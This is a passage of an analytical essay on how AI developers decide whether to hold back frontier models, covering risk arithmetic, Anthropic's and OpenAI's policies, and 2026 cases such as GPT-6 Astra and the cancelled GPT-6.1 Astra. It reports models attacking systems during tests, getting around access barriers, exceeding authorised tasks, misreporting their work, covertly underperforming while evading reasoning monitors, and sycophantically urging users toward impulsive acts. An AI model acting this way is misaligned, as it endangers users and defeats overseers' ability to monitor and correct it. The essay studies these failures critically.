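| Who bears the risk | Mainly the patients who take the drug | Potentially anyone, including people who never use AI |
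| Who decides | A public agency | The company that sells the models |

A developer could copy the structure immediately, while controlled trials of benefit would take longer and would suit some uses better than others. A trial can show whether a model helps radiologists find tumours, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer may not know the most important ones before release.

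The row on current treatments is also useful because it makes reviewers consider what a new drug adds to the drugs patients already have. Someone who takes the new drug still faces all of its side effects, however many similar drugs are on the market. Earlier AI models, however, can reduce the risk a new model adds as well as the benefit, because a would-be attacker may already be using one of them.

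### Putting a price on a rare disaster

Companies can count users, sales and hours saved. They have no comparable record for the disasters in their threat models, most of which have never happened, so they have to estimate the probability of each disaster from guesses about the steps leading to it.

Anthropic's August report estimates the risk from novel biological weapons. As Mowshowitz describes the estimate, each threat actor has a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, and each attempt has a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than Covid. If an attempt succeeds, the chance that someone releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident, is 5–20% per decade.

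Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. With ten such actors, the range is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest figures Mowshowitz mentions. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is between $500m and $200bn. A release with $20bn in benefits would pass easily at the low end of that range and fail badly at the high end. To judge a release, Anthropic would also need to know how much of that chance its own model adds.

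Mowshowitz thinks some of these inputs are far too low, especially the chance of an accidental release, and he asks how many threat actors Anthropic has in mind. Accepting his objections would raise the estimate. But even if Anthropic's ranges are right, they are too wide to settle the comparison.

A cautious developer could require a model's benefits to exceed the high end of the range of estimated losses. In practice, this would work much like a ceiling on risk, because few models would have demonstrable benefits large enough to outweigh the worst disasters.

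### Marginal risk and three similar models

Marginal risk is the risk one system adds, given the systems others have released or will release. The idea is sensible, but it can lead a group of companies to a result none of them would choose.

If three companies release similar models one after another, the first model gives both users and attackers something new, and the later ones add less for both. If a possible disaster would cost $1 trillion, each percentage point of risk adds $10bn to the expected loss.

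| Release | Added benefit | Added risk | Added expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | $9bn | 1.8 points | $18bn | Fails |
| Second model | $3bn | 0.2 points | $2bn | Passes |
| Third model | $3bn | 0.2 points | $2bn | Passes |
| All three together | $15bn | 2.2 points | $22bn | Fails |

A regulator that looked only at the second or third model would approve it, because releasing it would make the world $1bn better off. The three releases together still leave the world $7bn worse off.

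This can happen even if every company cares only about the good of the world. Suppose the three decide at the same time. If each expects the other two to release, each compares $3bn with $2bn and releases. If each expects the others to hold back, each compares $9bn with $18bn and holds back. In either case, no company can improve the outcome by changing its decision alone, so they have to act together to get from the bad outcome to the good one.

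The company that finishes first faces a harder judgement, because it has to guess whether a rival would soon release a similar model anyway. Releasing does about $1bn of good on balance if a rival would, but $9bn of harm if none would. The company therefore has to be more than 90% sure that a rival will release before the benefits outweigh the risks, and it has a commercial reason to believe that one will.

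The later releases pass only narrowly. If each added 0.3 percentage points of risk instead of 0.2, the benefit and the expected loss would be equal. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster to within a tenth of a percentage point, so a company could get whichever answer it wanted without saying anything obviously false.

A ceiling runs into the same difficulty unless the developer specifies which risk it limits. With a ceiling of 1 point, the second and third models pass if each company counts only the risk its own model adds. If each company instead counts the risk its model would pose with no similar model available, all three fail at about 1.8 points. This stricter way of counting prevents the whole $7bn loss if every company uses it. If only the third company uses it, after the others have released, the world loses $1bn of net benefit.

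These sums treat a dollar of benefit to one person as cancelling a dollar of loss to another. Suppose the first company keeps a third of the $9bn benefit as profit and has assets of $100bn. Even if a court made it pay for a disaster, it could lose no more than those assets, so its expected loss is $1.8bn, against a profit of $3bn. Everyone else gets $6bn of benefit and $16.2bn of expected loss. The shareholders can expect to gain from the release because other people bear most of the risk, and many of them may never use the model.

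### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy resembled the stricter ceiling. As Anthropic describes it, the company had committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy because of what it called a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue with weak ones, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The pause could then leave the world less safe.

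Anthropic also gave some practical reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards it had planned for later models also looked impossible for one company to achieve. For example, it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the future requirements loosely, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

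The three-model example supports this argument for a company that comes third. Once two rivals have released their models, the third company's pause cannot remove the 2 points of risk they have created, and it costs the world $1bn. The real loss might be greater, because the example leaves out the safety research and policy influence that a company could lose by falling behind.

The argument that a release adds little risk when a rival's model is already in use does not justify being the first to release. Mowshowitz believes Anthropic probably has the most capable models in the world. If so, the company will often be deciding whether to create a new risk.

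Anthropic defines a marginal-risk argument as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Each of the three companies in the example can regard the other two releases as unavoidable, although all three would be avoidable if the companies could make an agreement and check that everyone kept it. Anthropic accepts that this is why the industry needs outside governance, but its own decision to continue also makes it harder for its rivals to stop.

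Dividing developers into careful and careless ones is also somewhat circular. A company is careful because of what it does, and if it matches the pace of its least careful rival, it gives up at least part of what made it careful. Anthropic could answer that it still has better safeguards at the same pace. That is reasonable as long as the safeguards keep up, but outsiders cannot assume they will, because one set of platforms went eleven months without biological filters.

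The timing of the policy change is also disputed. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others press on, had not yet arisen. Changing the policy in advance avoided a rushed decision under pressure, but it also meant that nobody found out whether the old commitment would have held. Mowshowitz argues that a company should honour its thresholds even when it thinks a particular case should not count, because under pressure to release it will find reasons for an exception. He accepts that companies need to be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never adopt strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changing them, particularly when a decision is pending.

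METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies already allowed an exception. A developer could continue despite the danger if others were rushing ahead. Using the exception would be embarrassing, though, because the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe.

Anthropic's current policy keeps part of that idea. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution to risk is small. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and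 encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the Risk Report needs approval from more people than usual.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. This answers the criticism that the new policy forces it to keep up with its rivals, but it does not restore the old commitment, because pausing remains optional.

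### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced part of the old commitment with promises that apply only in certain competitive situations. Two of these promises concern "highly capable" models, a term that in this policy means models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Neither promise would apply to a model that crossed only a biological weapons threshold.

The most important one applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop another. Anthropic then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic has since determined, based on what it expected from future models, that it met the automated-research threshold, so this situation is no longer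 remote.

In the three-model example, the promise would rightly hold back the first company, but only with clear evidence that no rival is close. Suppose the first company thinks there is an even chance that a rival will release a similar model soon. Going ahead would do $4bn of harm on average (half of a $1bn gain and half of a $9bn loss), but the promise would not apply, because an even chance is not clear evidence that no rival is close. To match the example, Anthropic would have to hold back unless it was more than 90% sure that a rival would release.

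The promise also ends when the company loses its lead. If a second company catches up, each can cite the other as a reason to release, and if both do, the world gets $12bn of benefits and $20bn of expected losses. The delay would still have been useful if it gave the companies time to improve their safeguards or governments time to act.

Anthropic also promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall level of protection, and to delay its own models until it does, if every competitor that has, or will soon have, highly capable models can show that it has contained the risk. This would help preserve a good outcome once the companies had reached one. However, the promise does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot show this, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

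In less dramatic cases, Anthropic will make a significant effort to adopt a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay a release for this.

OpenAI has kept its ceiling, but it may lower its own safeguard requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, so a forecast is not enough. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

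These conditions are stricter than a comparison of marginal benefit and marginal risk. OpenAI cannot use the clause to justify being first, or use a model's benefits to make up for a meaningful increase in risk. But it is unclear what counts as "meaningfully" increasing risk. After the first release in the example, another model would raise the total risk from 1.8 to 2 points, which a company might reasonably call a small increase. If ten companies released models in turn on that basis, they would more than double the original risk.

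The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival can also allow a large drop in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60% and still meet the condition. The condition on overall risk might prevent such a large drop, but only if OpenAI's leadership decided that the extra risk was meaningful. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore the old level if the rival later improves.

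## When has a gate held a model back?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules leave them a lot of discretion, so this section looks at what they did when they had a reason to delay a model. It covers four cases from 2026, two from each company. Only one began with a published capability threshold, and OpenAI released that model within four weeks of announcing the problem. The one model that a company cancelled outright was cancelled for its behaviour, because it was more deceptive than the model before it and went beyond the tasks people gave it.

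| Case | Reason for holding back | Who decided | What the company held back, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Published threshold: possible Critical ability in cybersecurity | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Some training, for two weeks or more; the release, for several weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results on two tests of behaviour | OpenAI | The release, permanently; a successor came out seven weeks later |
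| Claude Mythos Preview | Ability to exploit security flaws as well as find them | Anthropic | General access; a safer version came out in June |
| Anthropic's next models | Voluntary: better security, alignment and misuse filters | Anthropic | Pretraining, for at least six weeks; use in capabilities research, for 14 days per model; general releases, until filters improve |

### GPT-6 Astra: from warning to release

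On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had rated all its earlier models High or lower, including GPT-5.6 Sol, its main point of comparison for Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model with Critical ability even when only the company's own staff use it, so OpenAI had to act before it was sure of the rating.

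The next day, OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had also started monitoring all of Astra's agentic work, in which the model uses tools and takes steps on its own. Automated monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and alert a security team that can interrupt the model.

OpenAI first told a reporter that it was slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's cyber capabilities. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* said the company had also voluntarily told the US government about the planned delay. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing the release of its own model because of cyber concerns.

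It is hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it made its systems more secure. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI would probably have lost some of this time even if Astra had stayed below Critical.

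Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI had also said early on that it would eventually release the model. The company was then still assessing Astra's abilities and strengthening its safeguards. Its review could therefore affect the date and conditions of the release, but before the review was complete, OpenAI had already publicly committed to releasing the model.

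On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, it released the model to a limited set of organisations and promised in *GPT-6 Astra* to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and developers "over the coming days". OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Vetted defenders would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

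That restriction made a large difference to what most users could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved demonstrating an attack on a software flaw with its ordinary safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the warning. It had not announced a launch date before the pause, so outsiders can't tell how long the pause delayed the release.

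### Was OpenAI right about Astra?

OpenAI made two judgements, that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough. The evidence for the first is stronger.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's code into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials without human guidance, it broke into a widely used browser and an operating system.

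An outside security company, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-style challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven in the top category. The Critical threshold concerns hardened systems, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its results may differ from OpenAI's because the testers defined "hardened" differently or allowed different amounts of time and computing power. Given OpenAI's own results, a lower rating would have been hard to defend.

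On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had both compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute concluded that this supported the Critical rating for both models. The simulation had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might have been harder to attack. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result is evidence of what Astra can do but not of whether the public version was safe to release.

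OpenAI relied partly on jailbreak tests for that. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to work on its earlier models. But half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise the attacks.

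A refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of attacks still work. In ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. But the public version also has filters that block dangerous answers, and OpenAI can restrict or close suspicious accounts. Four private companies attacked the model with these protections in place and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks, and it added protections against them before the launch.

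OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not attack anyone on its own initiative. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test in which the model faces a very hard task and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in more than half of the runs, and Astra in none. In another test, set in an office, the models received a warning or were refused access. Astra still tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes.

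The monitoring results were worse. OpenAI asked both models to do badly on a test on purpose and hide it. A monitor reading their reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time but Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding complex reasoning in innocent-looking text. But the finding weakens the case for release, because OpenAI was relying on monitors as a safeguard and on tests to measure what Astra could do.

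The UK institute also examined this before the release and found that Astra could control what its written reasoning revealed far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and could solve much harder problems without writing any reasoning down. These abilities could help it evade monitoring. The institute did not have time to finish testing whether Astra would do so during longer tasks, and OpenAI released the model without those results.

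In September, after the release, the institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. Simulations can't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use, but the finding shows that Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test did not carry over to every setting. OpenAI also cautioned, in a note added to the system card on 9 September, that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

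The system card describes the approval only briefly. Staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI published a summary but withheld details that could help attackers. Outsiders could therefore check a good deal, including the results of several independent testers, but they could not see the full argument that persuaded the leadership. Some critics think OpenAI should not have made the decision itself.

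Because of the threshold, OpenAI secured its training systems, improved the model's safeguards and restricted its most dangerous functions. It is less clear that the gate would have stopped the release if the safeguards had been somewhat worse, because OpenAI had not said in advance what results would be sufficient.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. The new version was supposed to be a major improvement, especially in working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which draws on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*.

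In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within what it was authorised to do and at reporting what it had done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, for these results. The two failures are worse together, because a person can often undo an unauthorised action if the model reports it, but may never learn of it otherwise.

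These tests measured what the model tended to do, so neither result crossed a capability threshold. The Preparedness Framework may still have mattered indirectly. If GPT-6.1 was as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would have needed to show that the model would not misuse that ability on its own initiative, which is harder to show for a model that exceeds its instructions.

Jain described the decision as a trade-off. In a statement quoted by Kobie (2026) in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, she said OpenAI wants a model to stay within scope while "also avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. A model that always looks for a way around obstacles gets more done than one that stops at each of them, but it is less safe because it sometimes does things it shouldn't. Her explanation suggests that OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 too persistent, but it does not identify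 a score at which the company would have released the model.

The timing may also have influenced the decision. OpenAI had recently admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and several American government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Another model that exceeded its instructions would have been a much bigger problem than it might have been a year earlier. This doesn't make the cancellation less sincere, but OpenAI might be more tolerant of similar test results when it has had no recent incidents.

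Outsiders had less information here than with GPT-6 Astra. A released model comes with a system card and anyone can try it, but when a company cancels a model, outsiders have to rely largely on the company's explanation.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

According to *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a summary of the *Journal*'s report, OpenAI said it would investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and guardrails, and use the same base model for further research. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after news of the cancellation.

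GPT-6.2 had recovered on one of the two problems, but apparently not fully on the other. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's summary of the results, which says that GPT-6.2 performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents' work, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting what it did, but released GPT-6.2 even though it was also worse on at least one measure of honest reporting.

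That could be reasonable if the decline was much smaller or concerned less serious omissions, such as leaving out a failed step rather than hiding an unauthorised action. To judge this, a reader would need all three models' scores on the same tests and the size of the decline that OpenAI was prepared to accept.

Mowshowitz doubts that matching GPT-6 Astra is good enough, because that model seemed "pretty misaligned" to him. He also points out that GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so it could behave worse in real use despite getting the same score. In some tests, GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.2 was also OpenAI's first public model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so it needed safeguards in one more area than the model it replaced.

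Some safeguards improved during the review, in one case because of an outside test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received early access on 26 October. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests in one test of dangerous biological assistance. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. After the update, the model refused every request in that test.

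The versions with all their safeguards had refused those requests throughout, so the public might have been protected even without the fix. But the model's own refusals are a backup in case the filters fail, and OpenAI would have released a model without that backup if SecureBio had tested only the finished product. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. It had no power to stop the release, but OpenAI produced updated versions a week after SecureBio's first findings, which suggests that the company could act on advice quickly when the problem was specific.

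OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak in some respects, so it made the model refuse more high-risk requests. Mowshowitz calls this a partial fix.

### Claude Mythos Preview: restricted without a threshold

Anthropic had restricted a model for similar reasons before OpenAI reached its Critical threshold. It gave only approved organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to MacRumors (2026), which mentions Apple as one of the partners, Anthropic did this because the model could exploit security flaws as well as find them.

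Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the company made this decision on its own judgement. The restriction still lasted longer than OpenAI's delay. The UK institute was testing Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. In August, MacRumors still described Mythos itself as limited to select companies.

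Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start in fixing flaws, but the restriction has to last long enough for them to make the fixes. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 Astra had a similar aim, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the two approaches. But OpenAI expected to give Astra to all its paying customers within days, which is little time to repair and update widely used software. Its longer restriction on the strongest cyber functions probably protected people more than the first stage of the rollout did.

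Anthropic's case shows that a company can hold back a model without a written rule, but then outsiders can't tell what would end the restriction. Partners and government testers could confirm that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, but they had no published standard for judging when a version was safe enough to release to everyone.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced three delays. It had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

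Anthropic delayed pretraining to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and would wait longer if necessary, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Amodei, no threshold or incident triggered the delay. OpenAI's pause in August, by contrast, followed an alarming test result. Acting earlier is safer, because securing the weights does not help once they have been stolen. But Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

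Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the delays would postpone the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the pretraining delay postpones it by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

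On this estimate, a six-week delay to pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days, about 5–7% as long, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Its staff can design better training methods, run smaller experiments and improve existing models, and the next model will benefit from that work when its training starts.

The 14-day wait is shorter but could have a larger effect, because it would apply again with each new frontier model. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The group expects this to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

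These figures come from a model of a process that has not happened yet, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. He also feels strongly that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Even so, the basic reason for the small effect is convincing: delaying one step achieves little if the work leading up to it continues.

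The estimate leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. Two or three extra days before dangerous AI arrives would hardly matter in themselves, but six weeks of security work could matter a great deal if it prevented the theft of a model's weights. To judge whether the delay was worthwhile, outsiders would need to know what protections Anthropic added and whether training would have started without them.

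Outsiders may have a better chance than in the earlier cases of checking whether a training run has really been put off. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who come from outside the company but have roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could see whether the run has stopped and what staff are doing instead. Everyone else depends on what the evaluators can publish.

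### Were the pauses publicity?

A company that calls its own product too dangerous to release invites suspicion, because it is also telling customers how powerful the product is. Kobie recalls that OpenAI withheld an early GPT model in 2019 because of its dangers, and later launched ChatGPT. If the 2026 pauses were mainly publicity, they should have done the companies little harm and made them look good.

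The Astra delay partly fits this description. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the delay as a selling point after the launch. In an interview quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, he said the model had taken a while because the company had set a new standard for safety, and that "it'll be worth the wait".

But the delay came at a bad time for OpenAI. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already releasing models more slowly than its rivals. Customers who wanted a better model that month could buy one elsewhere. Some of the burden also continued after the launch, because OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers have it use tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

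The stronger safeguards also made the product worse for some customers. In SecureBio's tests for the system card, Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol had allowed 99%, so Astra blocked nearly five times as many. A company that only wanted attention could have announced a pause and released the model with safeguards that customers would barely notice.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is even harder to explain as publicity. It led to headlines about a model that lied and cheated, on the same day that OpenAI was trying to persuade people at its annual developer conference to trust its agents with their work. OpenAI also gave up a model it had expected to use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The company limited the damage by updating two smaller models on 7 October and releasing GPT-6.2 in November, but it could not have counted on GPT-6.2 passing its tests in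 time.

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos are a more ambiguous case. The company gave up sales to the general public, but large companies could still use the model, and its reputation for dangerous abilities may have made them want it more. But Semafor reports that the model's capabilities also led to scrutiny from regulators.

The November delays are the most open to suspicion. Anthropic announced them less than two weeks after its stock market debut, in an essay that set out its proposals for new laws, and a visibly careful company has a better chance of influencing those laws. Existing models stayed on sale, and if Lifland is right about the pretraining delay, waiting would do little harm to Anthropic's long-run progress. On the other hand, its new shareholders had just bought into a company that was now holding back future products, and a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a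 three-month lead over a rival.

Nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate how much these decisions cost them. A delayed sale is lost only if the customer goes to a rival in the meantime, and the companies know far more about that than the public does. The visible costs, such as the cancelled launch and the extra monitoring, are large enough to rule out that all four decisions were for show. But they came from delays of weeks or a few months, which both companies could afford. Neither company has yet had to keep its best model off the market for a year while a rival sold a similar one.

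## How do gates fail?

In the four cases from 2026, a developer noticed a problem and held a model back, but reviews at OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta have gone wrong. The most serious failure harmed another company during a test, before anyone had to decide on a release.

### A test without approval: GPT-4 in India

A joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve Microsoft's and OpenAI's most capable models. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and later used them to review GPT-4. It is disputed whether Microsoft had already tried GPT-4 on the public by the time of that review.

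In 2022, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

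According to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary by the Indian news site Madhyamam Online, a *New Yorker* investigation published in April 2026 reported that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 in India in 2022. The investigation also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's clearance. Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, has denied this. He said the tests in India used no OpenAI models, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. OpenAI's spokesperson defended its safety record in general terms.

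If that is right, the board's review was only advisory in practice, even though it had the formal power to block a release. Microsoft had the model and could run it without the board's help, so the rule worked only as long as Microsoft chose to follow it.

The test may not have done much harm. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified about it in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed reliable processes before the technology became more powerful. Her argument is good, because a company that skips the review when it expects a model to be safe is relying on the judgement that the review is supposed to check.

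OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the joint safety board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, says that Altman did not tell them about the India test. In winter 2022 he told them that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. TechCrunch counts the India test among the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023.

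A similar allegation came up at the trial. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Musk's lawyer claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. According to the Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

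KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI. But Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether anyone skipped a review.

### Doubts that could not block a launch: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,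 which took about a day.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI had no rule for handling such a doubt. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used tests for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) mainly to track progress, and it had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the data from users. It chose the data, and later called this "the wrong call".

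The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of rating. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the test as well, so the test is unlikely to reveal the problem. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

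An average can also hide harm to a small share of users. Suppose an update pleases most users but seriously harms one in 1,000. The A/B test will look good, but among 500 million weekly users the update would seriously harm 500,000.

OpenAI initially said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have together caused the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, as saying the update also launched with a system message (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation) that had unintended effects. Reviewers therefore need to test the whole product as users will get it, including the system message.

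After the rollback, OpenAI said it would let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is consistent with this promise, but the company had poor test results to act on. It would be harder to hold back an update when the test results are good but a few experts are uneasy.

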